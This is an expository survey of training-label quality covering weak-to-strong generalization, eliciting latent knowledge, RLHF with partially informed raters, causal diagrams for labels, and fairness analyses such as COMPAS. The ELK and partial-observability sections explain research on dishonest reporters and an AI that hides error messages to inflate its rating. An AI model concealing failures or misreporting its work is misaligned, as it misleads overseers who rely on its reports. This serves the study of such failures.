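Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data may not reveal whether the student improves. In their example, each input has three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v, from which the student learns 2u + z. Two different targets are possible:

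| | Target is ½u + v | Target is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's mean squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's mean squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |

The student is worse than its supervisor in one case and better in the other, although the inputs, the labels and the student are identical in both. Telling the cases apart requires some correct labels.

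*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds a similar division in how quickly error falls as the amount of data grows. If the supervisor's error comes mostly from variance, meaning chance differences between training sets, a suitable student can always improve on the supervisor's rate. If it comes mostly from bias, the student can improve on that rate only in some settings. The student cannot improve on it if the supervisor was already optimally tuned.

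Several explanations of why students succeed also depend on limiting how closely they imitate the supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: students have greater capacity, stronger penalties on complexity, or less training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that too much training makes a strong model overfit the weak model's labels. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses networks in which the student learns the useful components first, so stopping training early keeps it from learning many of the supervisor's mistakes.

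Newer methods avoid copying the supervisor wholesale. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct, then filters the training data accordingly. It describes the result as "near-lossless". *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that directly imitating a weaker model lowers the student towards that model's level. Its method instead takes the difference between a better and a worse weak model and applies it to the student's starting point.

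### Separating the two reporters

When the labels are always right, developers can try to add cases in which an ordinary viewer would be wrong but someone else knows the answer. For example, a person could secretly tamper with the vault's camera and then label the video. A reporter that imitated an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong.

Christiano and colleagues answer that training might then produce a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. Suppose the person exploits one of 100 software flaws that people could think of. A viewer might check three others and miss it, while a reporter that checked all 100 would match every label. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

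AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training an AI that can explain its discoveries may cost far more than training one that only uses them. People could instead adopt the AI's own model of the world, but that model might have no concept that corresponds to a diamond. Each objection describes a way training could fail, but not how likely that failure is.

Another approach is to design the training objective to favour honest reporters. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video and the plan. A dishonest reporter could defeat this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a human would consider. Christiano's proposal trains honest and human-predicting answers together and adds carefully checked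 labels for cases ordinary labellers get wrong. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

Causal structure might also help tell the reporters apart. A dog causes barking, but a labeller's belief that there is a dog does not, so answers that track the belief should fail to show the causal relations that people expect. Christiano points out that if causation is defined by interventions, this helps only if some interventions make the labeller mistaken. In the vault, one such intervention is tampering with the camera, do(T = 1), which can change V and Y without changing Y*. But developers who can tamper with the camera and find out where the diamond is could simply add those cases to the training set.

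Christiano also considered requiring the answers to obey the conditional independencies that people expect. A human simulator might break them, because one misleading video can distort several beliefs at once. But people have a simplified picture of the world and expect some independencies that don't hold, so honest answers might break them too.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a careful rater can make systematic errors when some evidence is missing. In one early experiment, people rated a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches an AI in such cases.

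Let s be everything that happened, O(s) what the rater saw, and G(s) how good the outcome really was. The rater has a belief B about what could have produced the observation and judges it by its expected value. If developers assume that the rater saw everything, then with unlimited comparisons the value they learn, up to a constant, is

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

One of Lang and colleagues' examples is an AI that installs software while the rater reads its log. The AI can hide error messages. With invented values, suppose a successful installation is worth 6 and looks the same whether or not the AI would have hidden errors. A failure is worth −2 if the log shows it and −3 if the AI hides it, and making no attempt is worth 0. A hidden failure and no attempt leave the same log, and the rater thinks there is a one-in-three chance that such a log means a hidden failure. The rater therefore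 values it at −1. If half of all attempts succeed, the averages are:

| Strategy | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Make no attempt | 0 | −1.0 |

Training would favour hiding errors whenever the rater put the chance of a hidden failure below two in three. This could happen even with a careful, unbiased rater. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the AI behaved and reasoned perfectly, because the rater's expectations would then be right on average.

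In this failure, which they call deceptive inflation, the AI looks better than the best policy would because the rater overestimates it more. They call the opposite failure overjustification, in which the AI sacrifices real value so that the rater underestimates it less. For example, an AI might fill the log with unwanted detail to convince a sceptical rater that an installation worked.

Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases when observations are deterministic, the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. In these cases, the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so it must have more overestimation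 or less underestimation.

Developers could reduce the problem by modelling what raters see and believe. In four tests with a simulated rater whose beliefs were known, this approach produced the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the successes to luck, because the rater's choices did not fully determine the right values.

In the software example, successful installations look the same to the rater whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so we can infer only an average value for the two cases from the rater's choices. A reward model could assign a very high value to success with hidden errors and still predict every choice correctly. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings based on partial observations with more expensive ones from raters who have seen everything.

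## How far a label diagram can be trusted

Every correction described so far depends on its diagram being right. Weighting tested patients by their warning signs, for example, recovers the true risk only if no other hidden factor links testing to disease. Analysts can check some parts of a diagram against data and others by experiment. For the rest, they can work out how wrong the diagram would have to be to change a conclusion.

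### What data can refute

*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* explains that a causal diagram implies independences that an analyst can test. These all come from the diagram's missing arrows. Ellison and Rhoma (2025) point out in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools* that a saturated diagram, which has every arrow that the order of events permits, therefore cannot be tested this way.

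*Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* applied this process to its own diagram. It listed every independence the diagram implied and rejected those whose 95% confidence interval lay wholly outside −0.05 to 0.05. It then added arrows that seemed plausible and repeated the tests. The revised diagram fits better, but it cannot be independently tested on the same data.

Passing every test does not prove a diagram correct, because other diagrams may pass too. This can happen with only two variables. Suppose one program generates 1,000 skin lesions by choosing the diagnosis first (10% melanomas, 90% moles) and then the border, which is irregular for 80% of melanomas and 20% of moles. A second program chooses the border first (26% irregular) and then the diagnosis, which is melanoma for 31% of irregular lesions and 2.7% of smooth ones. On average, both produce 80 irregular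 melanomas, 20 smooth melanomas, 180 irregular moles and 720 smooth moles, so no number of lesions would show which program was running. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti et al., 2025) notes that choosing between X → Y and Y → X takes further assumptions or outside knowledge.

With three variables, data can rule out some diagrams. Let T be whether a doctor ordered a blood culture, N whether the chart names sepsis, and Y whether the record has a sepsis code:

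| Diagram | T and Y among all patients | T and Y among patients with the same N |
|---|---|---|
| T → N → Y | Associated | Independent |
| T ← N → Y | Associated | Independent |
| T ← N ← Y | Associated | Independent |
| T → N ← Y | Independent | Associated |

Hospital records could distinguish the last diagram from the other three, but not those three from one another. Timing rules out the third, because coders work from a finished chart. The choice between the first two matters in practice, because a policy of ordering more cultures would produce more codes if ordering a culture leads doctors to write "sepsis", but would have no effect if doctors order cultures because they have already written it.

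Two diagrams imply the same independences exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined. A completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG, summarises all the diagrams that imply the same independences. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having an arrow where all these diagrams agree on the direction and a plain line where they differ. For the first three diagrams in the table, the CPDAG is T — N — Y.

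### Why a hidden target makes testing harder

The photo-sharing diagram has five missing arrows. If the site knew whether every upload really broke the rules, and its routing rule were partly random, each missing arrow would imply an independence that the site could test. The site could also use the data to determine the direction of every arrow except the one between rule-breaking and flagging.

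Without the target, Y*, only two of the five tests remain. The site can check that blur is unrelated to flags among all uploads, and that it is unrelated to labels among flagged pictures in the training set. It cannot check that flags do not sway annotators. Suppose annotators label 40% of flagged pictures and 10% of unflagged ones "breaks the rules". Accurate annotators who never see the flags would produce these figures if those shares of each group really break the rules. But if users flag at random and 25% of both groups break the rules, annotators who see and trust the flags could produce the same figures. The site could not tell from its data whether it had the first case, where the labels are perfect, or the second, where they are often wrong.

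Extra measurements can restore some tests, as a fourth radiologist did for the assumption of independent errors.

### Learning a diagram from data

Causal discovery algorithms estimate the diagram from the data. The best-known, the PC algorithm, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if it finds that the pair is independent given some set of other variables. It then identifies colliders, directs as many of the remaining lines as it can, and outputs a CPDAG.

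*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) names three assumptions that analysts bring to such data:

- the Markov condition: each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are held fixed
- faithfulness: every independence in the data comes from the diagram and not from effects that happen to cancel
- causal sufficiency: no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones

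Training labels usually violate the third assumption, sufficiency, because the target is an unmeasured common cause. Given only flags and labels, the PC algorithm would join the two directly, although in the site's diagram they are associated only through Y*. Some other algorithms allow for hidden common causes but leave more of the graph undecided. *Partial and directional relationships between negative metacognitive beliefs and the big five*, a study of personality, acknowledges that its survey data cannot verify sufficiency and treats the learned diagram as exploratory.

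Algorithms also have to be given facts that people find obvious. In the medical study *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, the PC algorithm returned temporally impossible arrows until the researchers forbade any arrow into age or sex. Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025) complain that the field still evaluates its methods on toy datasets with simple measures. The case study *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?* found that algorithms could partly reproduce experts' results, but that the choice of algorithm and settings was itself subjective. Its best estimate came from an expert-drawn diagram.

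A compromise is to let experts guide an algorithm without overruling it. In *From Guess2Graph*, Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2026) use guesses from experts or language models to decide the order of the statistical tests, but the tests still determine the result.

### Objections to causal diagrams

In *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), Philip Dawid warned against reading causes into a graph that represents only independences. The graphs T → N → Y and T ← N → Y represent the same independences, so their arrows have no causal meaning on that reading. A causal reading adds a claim about what would happen if someone intervened. Dawid wants analysts to make that claim explicit by adding a node that shows whether a variable arose naturally or someone set it.

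This warning applies most strongly to diagrams learned from data. The photo-sharing site, by contrast, knows that flags affect routing because its own engineers wrote the rule. Many conclusions about labels also depend only on the independences in the diagram, not on what an intervention would do. For instance, whether selection changes P(Y | X) depends on whether S and Y are independent given X.

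The philosopher Nancy Cartwright disputes the assumption that someone can change one mechanism without changing the others. One of her examples is a carburettor, in which the shape of a single chamber affects several relations. Similarly, paying annotators per image instead of per hour may change both how carefully they label and which images they skip, so the equations for Y and S change together. An analyst who foresees this can add payment as a node with arrows to Y and S. But no diagram guarantees that the next change will affect only one equation, so the analyst has to check each change separately.

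The economist Guido Imbens argued in a 2020 review that causal graphs have had little influence on empirical economics. He also argued that the literature on graphs offers few convincing applications, and that graphs do not naturally express some assumptions economists rely on. The bail example supports the point about assumptions. The diagram with the judge as an instrumental variable was correct, but the formula also required that differences in leniency be unrelated to hidden risk, and no arrow represents that condition. Analysts can state such conditions alongside a diagram, in the notation of potential outcomes. The criticism about applications also has some force for labels, because much of the evidence that diagrams help comes from simulations and explanations of known failures.

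In 2020, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection to using social categories as nodes. An arrow from sex to choice of university department implies that sex exists first and then influences the choice. They argue that many such "effects" are part of what sex is as a social status, so nobody could change the category while leaving those effects in place.

One reply is to use a narrower node, such as the name or the recorded sex on a file. Researchers can change that detail and see whether an annotator's label changes. This tests a clear causal claim, but it misses any unfairness in the rest of the file. Another reply is that some uses of a group node, G, need no causal claim. To correct records that capture 80% of true cases in one group and 40% in another, an analyst needs to know the two rates but not what causes them.

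### Whether "toxicity" or "need" can be a cause

Garcea and colleagues' test for a cause is to change one variable while holding everything else constant. Toxicity fails this test as a cause of labels because nobody can make a comment less toxic without changing its words or context. Annotators respond to the words, so the arrow into the label should start at the text, X → Y. The link from the text to its toxicity is closer to a definition than to a cause.

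Analysts can easily mistake a definition for a cause. The COVID-19 study counted every trial without a control group as unblinded, then described having a control group as a cause of blinding. The coding rule itself guarantees an association between the two.

Health need raises a different difficulty because it summarizes many conditions. Curing a patient's diabetes and treating the same patient's heart failure would both reduce need, but they might reduce costs by different amounts, in which case the effect of need on cost has no single value. An analyst can replace need with nodes for particular illnesses, or keep it as a summary and avoid claims about intervening on it. Obermeyer and colleagues' main finding holds either way, because it compares the measured health of Black and white patients with equal scores.

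### How people draw diagrams

Researchers often publish causal diagrams without giving reasons for the arrows. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 diagrams from 66 studies. Researchers cited published evidence for the arrows in 11 diagrams and gave no basis for them in 50. In 39 cases the analysis departed from the diagram. Some researchers left out confounders that needed adjustment according to their diagram, mostly because the data were missing. Others adjusted for variables that, according to the diagram, did not need it. Only three of the diagrams showed a collider.

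Missing arrows need reasons even more than drawn ones do. According to *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, a review of 144 earlier diagrams from health research, the median diagram had 12 variables, 29 arrows and 46% of the arrows it could have had. Only four diagrams had every possible arrow. Large diagrams are also hard to read. Ellison and Rhoma report that the reviewers miscounted the variables or arrows in 39% of the diagrams.

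Experts given the same problem draw different diagrams. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues describe a diagram of Alzheimer's disease that began as five experts' separate drawings. These differed so much that the final version kept any arrow that at least two experts had drawn, so it may include arrows that the other three left out. In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people about the links between eight variables in a standard diagram of lung disease. The strength of their judgements varied widely from person to person, and they agreed far more on some questions than on others.

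Some disagreement comes from poor instructions and gaps in knowledge. In the first round of work on *ClimateCause* (2026), a dataset of causal statements from climate reports, two annotators agreed perfectly on which of 11 statements described a cause. Their agreement on the targets of those statements was slightly worse than chance. After discussion, each usually accepted the relations the other had found.

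Uncertainty about when a variable took its value, as with a sepsis code that has no time stamp, can multiply the number of possible diagrams. Ellison and Rhoma found that one published diagram about stroke treatment and kidney injury had more than 240 possible versions because the timing of two of its variables was uncertain.

Beginners make more basic mistakes. In *Might Temporal Logic Improve the Specification of Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs)?*, Ellison (2021) asked 85 medical students to draw a diagram by putting variables in chronological order. Of the 66 students whose diagrams Ellison assessed, 61 misclassified at least one variable, and 50 drew diagrams that would have led to biased estimates. The students misclassified 3.1% of confounders but 48.7% of mediators, the variables that lie between a cause and its effect.

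When experts disagree, *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends drawing a separate diagram for each position, including the least favourable one the analyst could defend, and showing which analyses each diagram permits. The photo-sharing site could draw one diagram in which flags influence annotators and one in which they do not, then report which conclusions hold in both.

### Diagrams drawn by language models

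Language models are trained on a lot of text about what causes what, and early tests suggested that they could draw causal diagrams better than algorithms that use data. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised the test diagrams, many of which date from the 1990s. When they gave a model the name of the lung disease diagram and a list of its variables, it reproduced every arrow, but it reproduced none of the arrows in the newer Alzheimer's diagram when given the same kind of prompt.

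They then compared methods by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A method that questions a language model step by step scored 0.93 on the lung disease diagram but 0.54 on the Alzheimer's one. Using the model's answers as a starting point for the PC algorithm raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. They deliberately used models trained before the newer diagrams appeared, so the results understate what current models can do. Current models may have been trained on the newer diagrams, so a fair test would need diagrams that weren't in their training data.

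*Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) found a similar trade-off when comparing methods with a diagram built by experts. Language models found more of the experts' links than purely data-driven methods did, but also added more spurious ones. A method that repeatedly checked a language model's proposals against data led to causal conclusions closer to the experts'. Both studies judged correctness against an expert-drawn diagram, which can hide disagreement among experts.

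Larger diagrams seem to need more than one prompt. According to *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026), earlier work had found that single prompts were accurate only for diagrams of up to five variables. The paper's five-step procedure used GPT-5-mini to draw diagrams for individual hospital patients. These diagrams averaged 14 variables and 21 arrows. Language models can also reason badly about a family of diagrams. Sun and colleagues report that models working in free text often lose track of the alternatives and judge a causal claim from a few nearby links. Writing out the CPDAG first improved the models' answers, provided the CPDAG was correct.

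### Sensitivity analysis

If nobody can test an arrow, an analyst can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict reoffending but are trained on arrests. It calls people who reoffend without being rearrested "hidden recidivists" and uses α for their share of a group.

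Suppose a group has 1,000 defendants, and the police later rearrest 400 of them. A tool had rated 200 of these 400 as high risk, along with 150 of the other 600. Now suppose that 100 of the 600 also reoffended, so α is 0.10. The tool's true error rates depend on how it had rated those 100 people:

| Ratings of the 100 hidden recidivists | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown to the analyst, who uses arrests | 25% | 50% |
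| All high risk | 10% | 40% |
| All low risk | 30% | 60% |
| Half high risk, like those rearrested | 20% | 50% |

The second and third rows are the extremes. If n is the share of all defendants without a rearrest, and h is the share who have no rearrest but a high-risk rating, then

(h − α) / (n − α) ≤ true false-positive rate ≤ h / (n − α)

The last row shows how a missing arrow can narrow each range to one number. If the chance of arrest after an offence is the same for everyone in the group, the diagram has no arrow from the input to the label, and the recidivists the police missed have the same mix of ratings as those they caught.

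Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, than for white ones. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. To keep the analysis simple, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that there were no false arrests and that all hidden recidivists were white. α can also stand for how much larger the share of hidden recidivists is among white defendants than among Black defendants.

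Calibration was fragile. In one statistical test, it could fail with α at 0.04, depending on who the hidden recidivists were, and at 0.07 it failed whoever they were. In another test, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to make it fail if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. That number rose only to 30 when no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden.

The score's ability to rank white defendants became just as uncertain. Its AUROC was about 0.69 for rearrest. For reoffending, it could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 with α at 0.05, and from 0.51 to 0.84 with α at 0.12, the value that would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. Even at that value, most of the possible patterns made the differences in error rates larger than the ones ProPublica had found.

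Hidden offending can also make a tool look worse than it is. Fogliato and colleagues built a second tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overstate the risk for white offenders. The records showed 13,552 white reoffenders. If there were another 1,001 hidden reoffenders, or 6.9% of the new total, the tool would be calibrated.

These are worst-case results. They show which conclusions depend on the quality of the labels, but not how many offences the police miss. For that, researchers need other evidence, such as surveys in which people report their own offences.

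### Checking an arrow by randomising

Developers control much of the labelling process, so they can test some arrows by experiment. The photo-sharing site could test whether flags sway annotators by showing the flags on a random half of its 4,000 flagged pictures and hiding them on the rest. If annotators labelled 46% of the pictures with visible flags "breaks the rules" and 40% of those with hidden flags, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the diagram would need the arrow F → Y. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the arrow is absent, since visible flags might make some annotators stricter and others more lenient.

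Developers can test instructions the same way, by giving a random half of the annotators a new version of a rule to see how much the wording affects the labels. They can compare annotators by assigning cases to them at random. If senior radiologists usually read the hardest scans, their labels may differ from trainees' labels because the scans differ. Random assignment removes every arrow into the choice of annotator, so any systematic difference that remains comes from the annotators.

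Randomised testing can reveal hidden reasons for selection. A hospital could test a random sample of the patients doctors would have left untested, then compare them with patients who had the same input and whom doctors chose to test. In the simulation of heart patients, those with the most reassuring ECGs had a 43.1% risk of disease if doctors had tested them and 7.2% if not. A random sample of 100 untested patients from this group would contain about seven cases, compared with about 43 in 100 tested patients, so even a small experiment could detect the difference. The test involves threading a tube to the heart, which is too risky to do without a medical reason, but a hospital might be able to randomise a safer test, such as a scan.

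Nobody can randomise a patient's disease or a defendant's past offences, but developers can test whether labels match the target by mixing in cases whose answers they already know. This test covers only the kinds of cases they include.

### Why accurate labels can still lead to unfair predictions

A correct diagram of the labels still leaves out how the model uses them. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) adds a node for the prediction, Ŷ, with arrows from the model's inputs, and a node for the loss, the score that training is designed to minimise, with arrows from the label, Y, and from Ŷ. The paper then compares the difference between groups in the average prediction with the difference in the average label.

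In their first example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test from their degree subject alone. Among men, 80% have degrees in mathematics and 20% in statistics, and among women the shares are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. If training minimises squared error, the best predictions are 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and the average predictions for men and women also differ by 1.2 points. If training instead minimises the number of wrong yes-or-no answers (zero-one loss) on the same labels, the best model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a difference of 60 points.

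Squared error does not always prevent this. In the second example, a model predicts the result of a final music test, Y, from an initial test, T. Half of the women and half of the men have high aptitude, M. Whatever their gender, 95% of people with high aptitude and 5% of the others pass the final test, so the labels do not favour either group. The initial test is biased, because all the men with high aptitude pass it but only 90% of the women with high aptitude do. Of the people with low aptitude, 5% pass the initial test.

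| Best prediction of passing the final test | Gender not an input | Women, gender an input | Men, gender an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the initial test | 90.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Failed the initial test | 9.5% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Average for all women | 48% | 50% | – |
| Average for all men | 52% | – | 50% |

The diagram contains the path G → T ← M → Y, where G is gender. The initial test, T, is a collider, so holding it fixed makes gender informative about aptitude, M. A woman who failed is more likely to be talented than a man who failed, but a model without gender as an input has to treat them alike.

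Ashurst and colleagues prove that this cannot happen to the best possible model if the loss rewards accurate probabilities, as squared error does, and the group is one of the inputs. With such a loss, it also cannot happen if the other inputs block every path between the group and the label, as degree subject does in the hiring example. Removing gender from the inputs to make a model fairer can therefore make it less fair. But the guarantee covers only group averages, and women who passed the initial test get a slightly lower prediction when gender is an input.

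Even when the diagram allows a wider gap between groups, the gap may not widen. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models for each type of loss, all with diagrams that allowed a wider gap. The gap grew by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models with zero-one loss and in 16% of those with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. A diagram can therefore rule out a wider gap, but confirming one requires data.

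How people use the prediction also matters. If the music school admits everyone with a predicted chance above 50%, it admits exactly those who passed the initial test, or 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women. Adding gender to the model does not change who is admitted, because every prediction stays on the same side of the threshold.
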